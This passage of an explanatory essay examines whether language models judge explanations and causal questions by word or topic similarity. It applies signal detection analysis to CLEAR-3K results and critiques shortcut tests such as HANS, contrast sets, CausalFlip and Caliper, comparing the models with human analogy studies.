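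Within each subject, accepted and rejected pairs are equally similar. But chemistry pairs have higher cosines, and the model accepts more of them, perhaps because it is weaker at chemistry. Chemistry makes up 50 of the 70 accepted pairs but only 50 of the 130 rejected ones. Pooling the subjects creates a similarity gap of 0.026 between accepted and rejected pairs, slightly larger than Phi-4-14B's, even though similarity doesn't affect any answer.

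The example depends on large differences between subjects, a full standard deviation in similarity and 30 percentage points in acceptance. Halving both cuts the gap to about a quarter of its size. Subject differences seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern in CLEAR-3K, but they could explain some of it. Liu and colleagues state that similarity affects judgments in every subject, but they report only MCCs by subject, not similarity scores or acceptance rates.

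Pooling can also hide a relationship. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) compared an index of a language model's internal representations with the model's accuracy on different topics in several languages. Within languages, accuracy fell as the index rose, and the correlation was often moderate or strong. When the languages were pooled, the correlation was only weakly negative, because the languages differed in difficulty. Similarity could likewise have a larger effect within school subjects than it does in the pooled figures.

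### Sensitivity and criterion

Comparing models by how often they accept related pairs mixes two things: how well they tell explanations from other statements, and how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates them. It assumes that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence that the reason explains the assertion, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the two standard formulas to language models:

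d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

On CLEAR-3K, H is the share of explanatory pairs that the model accepts, and FA is the share of related pairs it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair. The criterion, c, is positive for a model that tends to reject pairs and negative for one that tends to accept them.

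LLaMA3.3-70B accepts 85 per cent of explanatory pairs and 36 per cent of related ones. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.36) is −0.36, its d′ is 1.40 and its c is −0.34. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 1.40 | −0.34 |
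| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.19 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.43 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.48 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.55 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.53 | −0.27 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.92 | −0.82 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.18 | −0.54 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.12 | −0.92 |

In the LLaMA models, d′ rises with model size from about 0 to 1.40, so the larger models are much better at telling true explanations from merely related statements, contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggest. They still accept more related pairs because their criterion also shifts toward answering yes, which more than offsets the improvement.

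Their observation that performance levels off with size is better supported. Sensitivity hardly changes between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and d′ is about 1.5 for both of the largest Qwen2.5 models (32B and 72B), so size seems to help up to a point.

The criterion's trend, by contrast, varies by model family. It moves steadily toward yes in the LLaMA models but goes up and then down in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. Dong and colleagues found something similar when they asked 44 open models whether it made sense to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within families, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion also drifted with size within several families, but this relationship disappeared when they pooled all the models. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of zero despite being the same size.

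A positive criterion can also come from a bias toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. In four of 16 models, most of the apparent bias against using the tool was a bias toward answering "no". A similar check could be run on CLEAR-3K by asking whether the reason fails to explain the assertion. If LLaMA3.2-1B still answered "no" most of the time, its criterion of 1.15 would reflect a bias toward that word more than a strict standard for explanations.

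The prompt also affects a model's answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether people or AI systems had written German texts and told them the share from each. Most models with chat training changed their answers more than the stated shares justified, while models without it changed theirs too little. The CLEAR-3K prompt does not give the share of reasons that are explanations, which is 39 per cent across the whole collection but 62 per cent when both statements are true. A model that assumed 39 per cent would be too strict when both statements are true, and one that assumed 62 per cent would be too permissive across the whole collection.

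The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for explanatory and related pairs. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found that the evidence, measured by the probability a model gave its answer, varied more when the answer was right. In most conditions, the standard deviation for wrong answers was about 0.5 to 0.85 times that for right answers. With a ratio of 0.6, sensitivity in the LLaMA family would still rise with model size, from about −0.6 to 1.5. The improvement therefore does not depend on the assumption, although the exact values do, particularly for models that nearly always give the same answer.

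### How similarity moves the criterion

The same method can show what similarity does to one model's answers. Splitting the pairs at the overall average similarity of 0.574, and assuming a normal distribution in each cell of the matrix, gives these estimates for Phi-4-14B:

| | Accepts explanatory pairs | Accepts related pairs | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More similar pairs | 92% | 39% | 1.70 | −0.58 |
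| Less similar pairs | 85% | 29% | 1.58 | −0.24 |

The model tells explanations from related statements about equally well in both groups, since a difference of 0.12 in d′ could easily be chance. But it has a lower threshold for labeling a pair an explanation when the statements are similar, so it accepts ten more related pairs in every hundred and seven more explanatory ones.

The difference in criterion between similar and dissimilar pairs is slightly smaller than the unexplained difference in criterion between the two published sets of results for this model. The main results give a d′ of 1.54 and a c of 0.00, while the counts in the similarity matrix give a d′ of 1.66 and a c of −0.40.

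People show a comparable pattern when they judge whether arguments are valid. They tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers." Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall, believable conclusions made people more willing to call an argument valid but didn't change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, though the effect of believability varied with reasoning ability.

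However, a shift in c does not show that a model applies a lower standard to similar pairs. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, point out that two different processes give identical acceptance rates in such experiments. People might need less evidence to accept a believable argument, or the argument might seem stronger to them while their threshold stays the same.

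In CLEAR-3K, similar pairs may really provide more evidence of an explanation, as with water, oxygen and rust. A model that responded to this extra evidence would have the same d′ and c as one swayed by shared wording.

### A regression on the real pairs

A better analysis would use the individual pairs and predict the model's yes answers from the true label, the similarity and the subject together:

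P(yes) = Φ(b₀ + b₁L + b₂S + b₃LS + subject)

L is 1 for an explanatory pair and 0 for a merely related one. S is the pair's similarity, measured in standard deviations from the average. Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. The last term is a separate constant for each school subject. Trippas and colleagues note that a regression of this form, with believability instead of similarity and no subject term, is mathematically equivalent to the equal-variance signal detection model.

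The coefficient b₁ is the model's sensitivity for pairs of average similarity. b₂ is how much a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raises its tendency to accept a related pair, and b₃ is how much sensitivity changes as similarity rises. Without the subject term, the published figures for Phi-4-14B imply a b₁ of about 1.6, a b₂ of about 0.2 and a b₃ of about 0.1. The true label therefore affects the model's answers far more than a one-standard-deviation change in similarity does.

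Adding the subject constants shows whether the estimate of 0.2 survives comparison within subjects. If it falls to zero, the pattern came from pooling, as in the chemistry and history example. Letting sensitivity differ by subject also helps, since biology is harder for models than mathematics. For a collection of reasoning tasks, *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) similarly estimates how each model does on questions whose right answer is "Yes" and on those whose right answer is "No", first across all tasks and then for each task. The same approach would reveal a model that favors "Yes" only in certain subjects.

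The subjects need to be in one regression because most have too little data to analyze alone. If biology has the same mix of questions as the whole collection, it has about 145 related pairs. A gap of 0.024 among them would give a t-statistic of only about 1.7, so a real effect could easily look like chance.

The regression should also include the length of both statements and the number of words they share. To test whether similar pairs are closer to real explanations, teachers who haven't seen the models' answers would need to rate how far each related reason goes toward explaining its assertion. If b₂ falls to about zero once the regression includes these ratings, the model was probably responding to partial explanations. If it stays near 0.2, shared wording or topic becomes a more likely cause. The rest of the analysis needs no new questions or model runs, since making the published matrices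 already required a similarity score, a true label and a model's answer for every pair.

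## Changing the answer but not the wording, and the wording but not the answer

A regression can adjust only for measured differences. Similar and dissimilar pairs in CLEAR-3K may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how often their facts appear in textbooks. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing one feature of an item and keeping everything else the same.

One useful change to a test question is to keep the wording nearly the same but make a different answer correct. A model that relies on wording will then keep its old answer, which is now wrong. It is also useful to reword the question without changing the correct answer. Such a model may then change its answer when it shouldn't.

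### Label-flipped pairs and pair accuracy

Take the assertion "Iron rusts faster in seaside towns" and two reasons, both true:

- The air in seaside towns contains more salt.
- The air in seaside towns contains more gulls.

The salt explains the assertion and the gulls don't. Each reason has a Jaccard overlap of 3/11, or 0.27, with the assertion, so a rule that answers from word overlap has to accept both or reject both. Two items like these, with nearly the same wording and opposite right answers, are a label-flipped pair. (An embedding model might still score the salt higher, since salt and rust often occur in the same texts. Anyone who builds such pairs should check them on the similarity measure they care about.)

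Item accuracy counts each item separately. Pair accuracy counts a pair only if the model gets both members right. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives both members the same answer every time | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each item | 50% | 25% |
| Knows half the pairs and answers alike on the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Gets 75% of items right, with errors scattered at random | 75% | 56% |

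More generally, suppose a model gets both members right in a share p of the pairs and exactly one right in a share q. Its item accuracy is

a = p + q/2

An item accuracy of 75 per cent is therefore compatible with any pair accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. With yes-or-no questions, getting exactly one member of a pair right means giving both members the same answer, so q is the share of pairs in which changing the item didn't change the model's answer. A benchmark with label-flipped pairs should report pair accuracy, because item accuracy alone doesn't determine q.

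Accuracy on single items can be much higher than accuracy on pairs. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tests whether models keep track of something's current value during a conversation. Qwen-7B-IT chose the right value in 43.4 per cent of items but got both members right in only 2.7 per cent of pairs. By the formula, it got exactly one member right in about 81 per cent of pairs, as you would expect from a model that usually picks the same value in both versions. Llama-70B-IT had a pair accuracy of 72.1 per cent.

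### HANS and the overlap shortcut

The best-known test of this kind concerns entailment, not explanation. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced a test called HANS, aimed at three shortcuts:

| The shortcut assumes that a premise entails | Right | Wrong |
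| --- | --- | --- |
| any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

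To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 items from each. The shortcuts give the right answer on half the items and the wrong answer on the other half. The two halves come from different templates, so HANS has no ready-made pairs, but comparing accuracy on the two halves serves a similar purpose.

Four models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, almost always answered "entailment", so they got nearly everything right on the half of the test where the shortcuts work and usually less than 10 per cent on the other half. BERT, the strongest of the four on MNLI, scored 0 per cent when the only change was to swap subject and object. Crowd workers' mistakes were spread almost evenly. They got 75 per cent of the entailments right and 77 per cent of the rest. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.

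The models probably learned to rely on word overlap from MNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But some of that success may come from new shortcuts. In one experiment, they left out the examples in which a passive sentence entails an active one and kept those in which it doesn't. BERT then got 0 per cent of the omitted kind right, probably because it had learned to answer "no" whenever the first sentence was passive.

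The shortcut also appeared in models trained on very few examples. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained RoBERTa-large on 16 MNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7 per cent on the half of HANS where word overlap helps and 7.4 per cent on the other half. The average, 53 per cent, could be mistaken for guessing, but the model was following a rule very consistently. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT showed the same pattern after ordinary training, scoring 52.4 per cent overall and 9.5 per cent on the items where word overlap misleads. Training it to resist shortcuts that a program had found raised its score on those items to 54.3 per cent, with large differences between runs.

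Larger language models do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on HANS without any examples. Adding a formal graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised its accuracy on HANS to 87 per cent but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 91 to 75 per cent. Min and colleagues found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o answer "non-entailment" more often. In signal detection terms, the graphs shifted the model's criterion, which helped on HANS. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find.

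### Contrast sets

HANS has a narrow vocabulary and tests shortcuts that its designers already suspected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general method. Experts edit items from an existing test slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. An original item and its altered versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets every item right. With one altered version per original, consistency is the same as pair accuracy.

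The team did this for ten benchmarks. These are three of them:

| Benchmark | Altered items per set | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, altered items | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two images?) | about 2 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

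The IMDb figures show what the model's mistakes had in common. Average accuracy on the original and altered reviews is 89.0 per cent and pair accuracy is 77.8, so q is about 22 per cent. That leaves almost no pairs in which the model got both reviews wrong. Nearly every mistake came from giving the same verdict to a review and its opposite. (The calculation is approximate, because the 93.8 per cent covers the whole IMDb test and not just the reviews that the experts altered.)

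The altered reviews were about as easy for people as the originals. Team members who hadn't written the changes scored 94.3 per cent on the original reviews and 93.9 per cent on the altered ones. Consistency is hard to compare across benchmarks because a set with more items gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model doesn't follow the intended rule near that item, but passing doesn't confirm that it does, because nobody can try every possible change. Results for recent models on these sets are also hard to find.

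Each altered item needs a correct label, and models can't yet be relied on to check the labels without people. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared model judges with people on whether an edit had changed the right answer, and even the best judge differed from the people by an average of 22.78 per cent. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) raises another problem, for tests that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. If the models that check the labels choose the same sentences as the models being tested, the check keeps the pairs on which the tested models do well. In a test of explanations, a model that labels gulls as a cause of rust would remove the pair that could expose its mistake.

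### The questions in CausalFlip

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, applied the idea to causal questions and added a twist, which is to train a model on one member of each pair and test it on the other. Each pair of questions is about three events, X, Y and Z. There are three sets of questions, named after the ways in which three events can be connected:

| Set | Base structure | First question | Second question | Opposite structure |
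| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | Z causes both X and Y | Does X cause Y during Z? No | Does Z cause both X and Y? Yes | X causes Y, and Z causes neither |
| Chain | X causes Y, and Y causes Z | Does X directly cause Z, given Y? No | Does X increase Y, which then increases Z? Yes | X causes Z without involving Y |
| Collider | X and Y each cause Z | Does X cause Y, given Z? No | Do X and Y each cause Z? Yes | X causes Y, and neither causes Z |

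In one confounder pair, the answer is no when the question is whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season, and yes when the question is whether monsoon season increases both.

If every pair were like this, a model could answer "no" to the first form of question and "yes" to the second without considering the events. Half of the pairs therefore use events with the opposite structure, such as typing practice, typing speed and city budget week. Typing practice does improve typing speed, and budget week causes neither, so the answers become "yes" to the first form and "no" to the second. Wang and colleagues also wrote half of the pairs as questions and half as statements to judge. They replaced events that appeared too often in one category, as well as questions that an embedding model placed close to many others.

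The two questions in a pair are worded less alike than in the salt and gulls example because they ask about different relations among the same events. A model can easily tell the two forms apart, but it can't determine the answer from the form or the events alone.

One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test set. A model that repeats the label it learned for the same events would get every test question wrong.

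### What training on half of each pair did

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, before and after several kinds of training. Each set has 1,000 test questions, and the figures are percentages of right answers:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written step, then answer | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
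| Written step, gradually ungraded | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Written step, with irrelevant text | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Gradually ungraded, with irrelevant text | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

They take the low scores after answer-only training as evidence that the model relied on semantic correlations. But pure copying of the training labels would have driven its accuracy toward 0. Even if the model had copied the label for just a tenth of the questions and otherwise done as well as before training, its confounder score would have fallen from 52.9 to 47.6 per cent. It actually fell by half a point, and the other two scores rose slightly.

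The training may have taught the model very little, since it made only three passes through the data and changed only a small number of added parameters. Copying on some questions and learning on others could also have canceled out, but neither is visible in the scores. A second model, IBM-PowerMoE-3B, was between 0.4 and 1.1 points less accurate after answer-only training. Wang and colleagues see the same vulnerability in this model, but differences of this size are well within chance for 1,000 questions, and its accuracy was near 50 per cent before the training.

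Training with a written step made a big difference, but the steps contain the causal structure on which the test question depends, so a model could answer from memory without judging any causes. In the step for the first question of a base confounder pair, no causal path leads from X to Y, and adjusting for Z removes the remaining connection between them. In the monsoon example, this means that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams and that the season affects both. The held-out question is whether the season causes both.

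The labels alone contain the same information. A "no" to the first question identifies the base structure, so the answer to the second must be "yes". A model that learned to reverse the remembered label would score 100 per cent. The written steps make this deduction much easier, which may be why they helped so much. It is unclear why they helped least on the chain questions.

A fairer test would keep all questions about some events out of the training data. If a model trained on questions about the monsoon could then answer both questions about a heat wave, ice cream sales and sunburn, recall couldn't explain its success. Both questions in each pair would also be in the test, so Wang and colleagues could report pair accuracy for the trained model. With the present split, they can report it only for the untrained model.

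The last two rows of the table come from the noisy-prefix test, in which Wang and colleagues inserted the same irrelevant passage before every written step in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points with ordinary written steps and 9.2 points when training gradually stopped grading the model on them. Grading stops first for the opening words of a step, then for more and more of it, so that the answer counts for more.

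Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary written steps leave a model more dependent on semantics. But the irrelevant text was identical for every question, so it couldn't favor either answer. The drop shows that the extra text interfered with learning or answering, not that the model chose answers by similarity. The comparison also favors the gradual method, because the irrelevant text comes first and that method stops grading the first words. Putting the text after the written step would remove this advantage.

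### Swapping the assertion and the reason

The simplest way to change the answer but not the wording is to swap an explanation's assertion and reason. A symmetric similarity score stays the same, but the explanation usually no longer holds. In CLEAR-3K's geometry example, the rule about linear pairs explains why the angle is 110°, not the other way around.

Liu and colleagues could reverse the order of the statements in all 1,177 explanatory pairs in CLEAR-3K. According to their similarity matrix, Phi-4-14B accepted 89 per cent of these pairs in the original order. If it relied only on symmetric similarity, it would accept about 89 per cent of the reversed pairs too. A much lower rate would show that the order of the statements affects the model's answers.

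Rejecting reversed pairs wouldn't quite show that a model understands explanation. Reasons in exam questions are often general rules and assertions particular cases, so a model could reject a reversed pair because the particular case comes second. Some explanations also work in both directions, as poverty and poor health can each help explain the other, so people would have to relabel the reversed pairs. It would help to include some pairs that become explanations only when reversed, because otherwise a model could score well by rejecting anything in an unusual order. *Predicting Directionality in Causal Relations in Text* (2021) gives an example of such a pair from existing data, which is labelled non-causal but would be causal if its two parts were swapped. In that study, BERT and a related model did worse at predicting direction when the cause and effect were in separate sentences or the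 text had no explicit causal wording, and both conditions apply to assertion-reason questions.

There appears to be no published experiment that reverses assertion-reason questions. The closest work concerns entailment and simple causal questions. For example, buying a car generally entails owning it, but the reverse isn't true. The Levy/Holt dataset includes the reverse of every question, and *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022) uses its 1,784 purely directional questions, half with the answer yes and half no. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) points out that a method that ignores direction can only perform at chance on these questions. On the full dataset, a RoBERTa model scored 77.7 per cent on a scale where chance is 0. That score doesn't clearly show that the model grasps direction, because the full dataset also contains many paraphrases,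 for which the order doesn't matter.

*Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024) tested models on sentences with "so" and "that", where causation can run in either direction. In "It was so cold that the pipes froze", the cold causes the freezing, while in "I was so glad that you came", the coming causes the gladness. Two of the prompts pushed every model toward answering "yes" whatever the sentence. The GPT models did better when they had to choose between the two directions. A "yes" bias would leave item accuracy on reversed pairs near 50 per cent and push pair accuracy toward 0, so it would be easy to mistake for reliance on similarity. Testing the same items with both yes/no questions and a choice between directions would help to separate the two.

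A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used matched questions about whether one thing causes another and whether the second causes the first. They focused on 80 items set in imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered between 35.0 and 52.5 per cent of these correctly. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations recovered the right answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time, despite being trained only on items that agree with common sense.

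It is less certain whether the models can use that information. Adjusting the activations along the single direction that Ding and Zhang identified hardly changed the answers, but copying in the whole activation state from a matched commonsense item corrected 57 per cent of the 42 answers that one model got wrong. *Lost with a Map* also found that when a classifier failed to find the current value in Llama-70B-IT's activations, the model still gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time. Low pair accuracy is therefore stronger evidence about how a model answers than about what it has learned.

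A sentence can mention the effect first without reversing the explanation. "Ice made the road slippery" and "The road was slippery because of the ice" make the same causal claim. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested models on texts rewritten to put either the cause or the effect first. Some models did markedly worse when the effect came first, especially without explicit words such as "because". The right answer was the same in both versions, so any change in a model's answers came from the wording.

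### Replacing names with placeholders

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, changed the wording more drastically by replacing the names of things in causal questions with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. They mainly used CLadder, a collection of yes-or-no questions that supply probabilities. In one question, an alarm has a 42 per cent chance of ringing for people who don't drink coffee and a 66 per cent chance for people who do, and the task is to say whether drinking coffee increases the chance. The answer is yes, and it should still be yes if coffee becomes X₁ and the alarm becomes X₂.

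The names matter because they offer a second route to the answer. Another question asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol, which sounds absurd, and the right answer is no. The numbers lead to the same answer by a longer route. Patients have an 8 per cent chance of having a sister if they are assigned a drug and 48 per cent if they aren't, and their chances of low cholesterol are 76 and 71 per cent. If the drug affects cholesterol only through the sister, as the question seems to assume, the effect of having a sister is

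(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

So having a sister lowers the chance. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" to the original question with a confidence of 0.988, but "yes" to the version with placeholders with a confidence of 0.547.

CLadder has three kinds of question. Observational questions are about what tends to go with what, interventional ones about what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactual ones about what would have happened otherwise. For the five smaller models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was:

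| CLadder questions | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observational | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Interventional | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |

The average accuracy of nine larger models, with 70 billion parameters or more, fell by 6.7 points on the interventional questions, from 64.2 to 57.5 per cent. The placeholders removed about two thirds of the smaller models' advantage over guessing, which would score 50 per cent, and about half of the larger models' advantage.

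Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders can't simply make questions harder, because accuracy on observational questions didn't fall. But the models were already guessing on those questions, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. The same problem affects a second check. CLadder has a subset with invented words in place of familiar names, and on its interventional questions the average drop was almost zero. This fits the idea that familiar names had been helping. However, one model answered "no" to every one of these questions, another answered "yes" to 92 per cent, and the other three scored near chance, so a drop was hardly possible.

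The low accuracy on invented words is more informative than the absence of a drop. Those questions never had familiar names, so the replacement program can't have caused the models' poor results on them.

Flaws in the altered questions may be partly to blame for the main result. Yu and Zhou print three of these questions, chosen for their large drops in confidence, so they may not be typical. In the coffee question, the program changed "drinking coffee" to "X₂ coffee" but left "drink coffee" as it was, so a reader has to guess that the two are the same. In a question about whether taking a drug causes freckles, freckles become X₃ in the given probabilities, but the final question is about X₂, which stands for "treatment". Unless this is a misprint, the altered question is no longer equivalent to the original. The printed questions also omit any description of what causes what. If the models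 didn't see one either, the numbers wouldn't always be enough to answer the question, and the placeholders would have removed a useful hint about the causal structure. Yu and Zhou could have the program that generates CLadder's questions write them with placeholders from the start.

One result suggests that some models do use the numbers. On the questions about whether one thing raises the chance of another, Qwen2.5-14B scored 77.9 per cent with names and 74.8 per cent with placeholders. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 13 to 14 points on the same questions and ended at 55 to 57 per cent.

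### Removing the knowledge needed to answer

Yu and Zhou also tested two benchmarks of everyday reasoning. CRASS has 274 what-if questions with four options each, and e-CARE asks which of two statements is the more plausible cause or effect. These benchmarks have no list of variables, so a program replaced every noun. The average drops were much larger:

| Benchmark | Smaller models | Larger models |
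| --- | --- | --- |
| CLadder, interventional | 61.8 → 54.2 | 64.2 → 57.5 |
| CRASS | 74.8 → 47.8 | 91.6 → 62.0 |
| e-CARE | 68.3 → 57.2 | 81.1 → 63.0 |

(The CRASS and e-CARE averages leave out a small model that gave the same answer to everything.)

These drops are harder to interpret than the one on CLadder. Replacing the nouns in the slippery-road example turns the assertion into "The X₁ is slippery this X₂" and one possible reason into "X₃ covers the X₁ this X₂". That reason explains the assertion if X₃ is ice but not if it is sand, and even someone who understands roads and ice can't tell which it is. A careful reader can usually still work out the answer to a CLadder question from the numbers that remain, but readers need the nouns in an everyday question to know which knowledge to apply, so removing them removes part of the task.

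The larger models still got 62 per cent of the altered CRASS questions right, when guessing would give 25 per cent, so the remaining verbs and adjectives must have helped. Yu and Zhou didn't test people on the altered questions, which would have shown how many anyone could get right. When the program replaced more nouns, models more often got a question wrong that they had previously got right. On e-CARE, this happened 21 per cent of the time with up to two nouns replaced and 37 per cent with eight or more. Yu and Zhou interpret this as reliance on familiar words, but losing more of the information needed to answer would have the same effect.

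For assertion-reason questions, a better change would reduce the shared wording but keep the facts. "Ice covers the road this morning" could become "The tarmac froze over during the night". The related but wrong reason, "The road is busy this morning", could become "Traffic is heavy at the moment". A teacher would have to check that each new version is still true and has the same right answer. If a model then accepted fewer reasons of both kinds, shared wording had made it more likely to accept a reason. If its acceptance rates didn't change, the link between similarity and acceptance in CLEAR-3K probably came from something else, such as the topic or partial explanations.

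### Answering without written reasoning

In the main Caliper experiments, the models had to answer at once. For CLadder, Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. For the other benchmarks, they compared the probabilities of the options. The models therefore couldn't write out a calculation like the one for the sister and the cholesterol, and familiar names may matter more when a model can't do that.

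They also tried prompts that asked the smaller models to work through the problem in steps. One left 48 per cent of responses without a readable answer, possibly because the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut many of them off. A more structured prompt reduced the average drop from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. Showing the models five solved examples worked better for Qwen2.5-14B, which then got 72.2 per cent of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64.0 per cent of the original questions without examples. The model could evidently handle placeholders once it had seen how to treat such questions, even though the examples used ordinary names.

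DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, dropped 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, less than the average large model on all three benchmarks. About a fifth of its responses gave no valid answer, but Yu and Zhou found a drop whether or not they counted these as wrong. It was the only reasoning model in the study, which included no closed commercial models. The 6.7-point average for large models is therefore weak evidence about current systems that reason at length before they answer.

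## How far related material misleads people and current models

Related material can lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't simply pick whatever is closest in topic or wording. Someone who can solve a problem may still get it wrong more often when a wrong answer is tempting. Psychologists have measured how often this happens, which gives a standard for judging models' results.

### Students and tempting answers

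In *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy*, Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues (2022) gave 241 American undergraduates 60 incomplete analogies with two possible answers each. One was "tarantula is to spider as bee is to what?" The right answer is "insect", because a tarantula is a kind of spider and a bee is a kind of insect. Some students chose between "insect" and "hive", and others between "insect" and "yellow".

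In half of the analogies, called near, both pairs of words came from similar subjects. In the other half, called far, they came from different ones:

| Type | Analogy | Right answer | More related distractor | Less related distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near, category | tarantula : spider :: bee : ? | insect | hive | yellow |
| Near, cause | fracture : cast :: incision : ? | scar | surgery | stumble |
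| Far, category | wrench : tool :: sad : ? | mood | happy | loss |
| Far, material | flour : tortilla :: silk : ? | tie | fabric | worm |

"Surgery" is a particularly good distractor because it causes an incision, while the analogy calls for an effect.

Jones and colleagues measured relatedness mainly by latent semantic analysis, subtracting each cosine from 1 to get a distance. The average distance from the third word of the analogy was 0.43 for the more related distractors, 0.72 for the right answers and 0.88 for the less related distractors. A rule that always picked the word closest to the third one would get nearly every "hive" question wrong and nearly every "yellow" question right, scoring about 50 per cent overall.

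*Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?* (Petersen and van der Plas, 2023) reports that the students answered about 84 per cent of the questions correctly. The same questions were later given to language models. The students' accuracy was lower with the more related distractors, by 7.3 points in near analogies and 15.4 points in far ones. Each student answered equal numbers of all four kinds of question, so these figures imply accuracy of roughly 78 per cent with the more related distractors and 90 per cent with the less related ones. The difference was 5 points on questions about categories (89 against 94 per cent) and averaged roughly 15 points on the others, which concerned causes and materials.

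A simple model shows how much answering by relatedness could produce this difference. Suppose students follow the closest-word rule on a share s of the questions, and on the rest get a share r right whichever distractor they see:

More related distractor: (1 − s)r = 0.783

Less related distractor: (1 − s)r + s = 0.897

Then s is about 0.11 and r about 0.88, so on this account students answer by relatedness about one time in nine. They may also never use the rule and just find "hive" harder to reject. The test encouraged quick answers, showing the incomplete analogy for half a second and the options for a quarter of a second before the prompt to respond. With more time, the difference might have been smaller.

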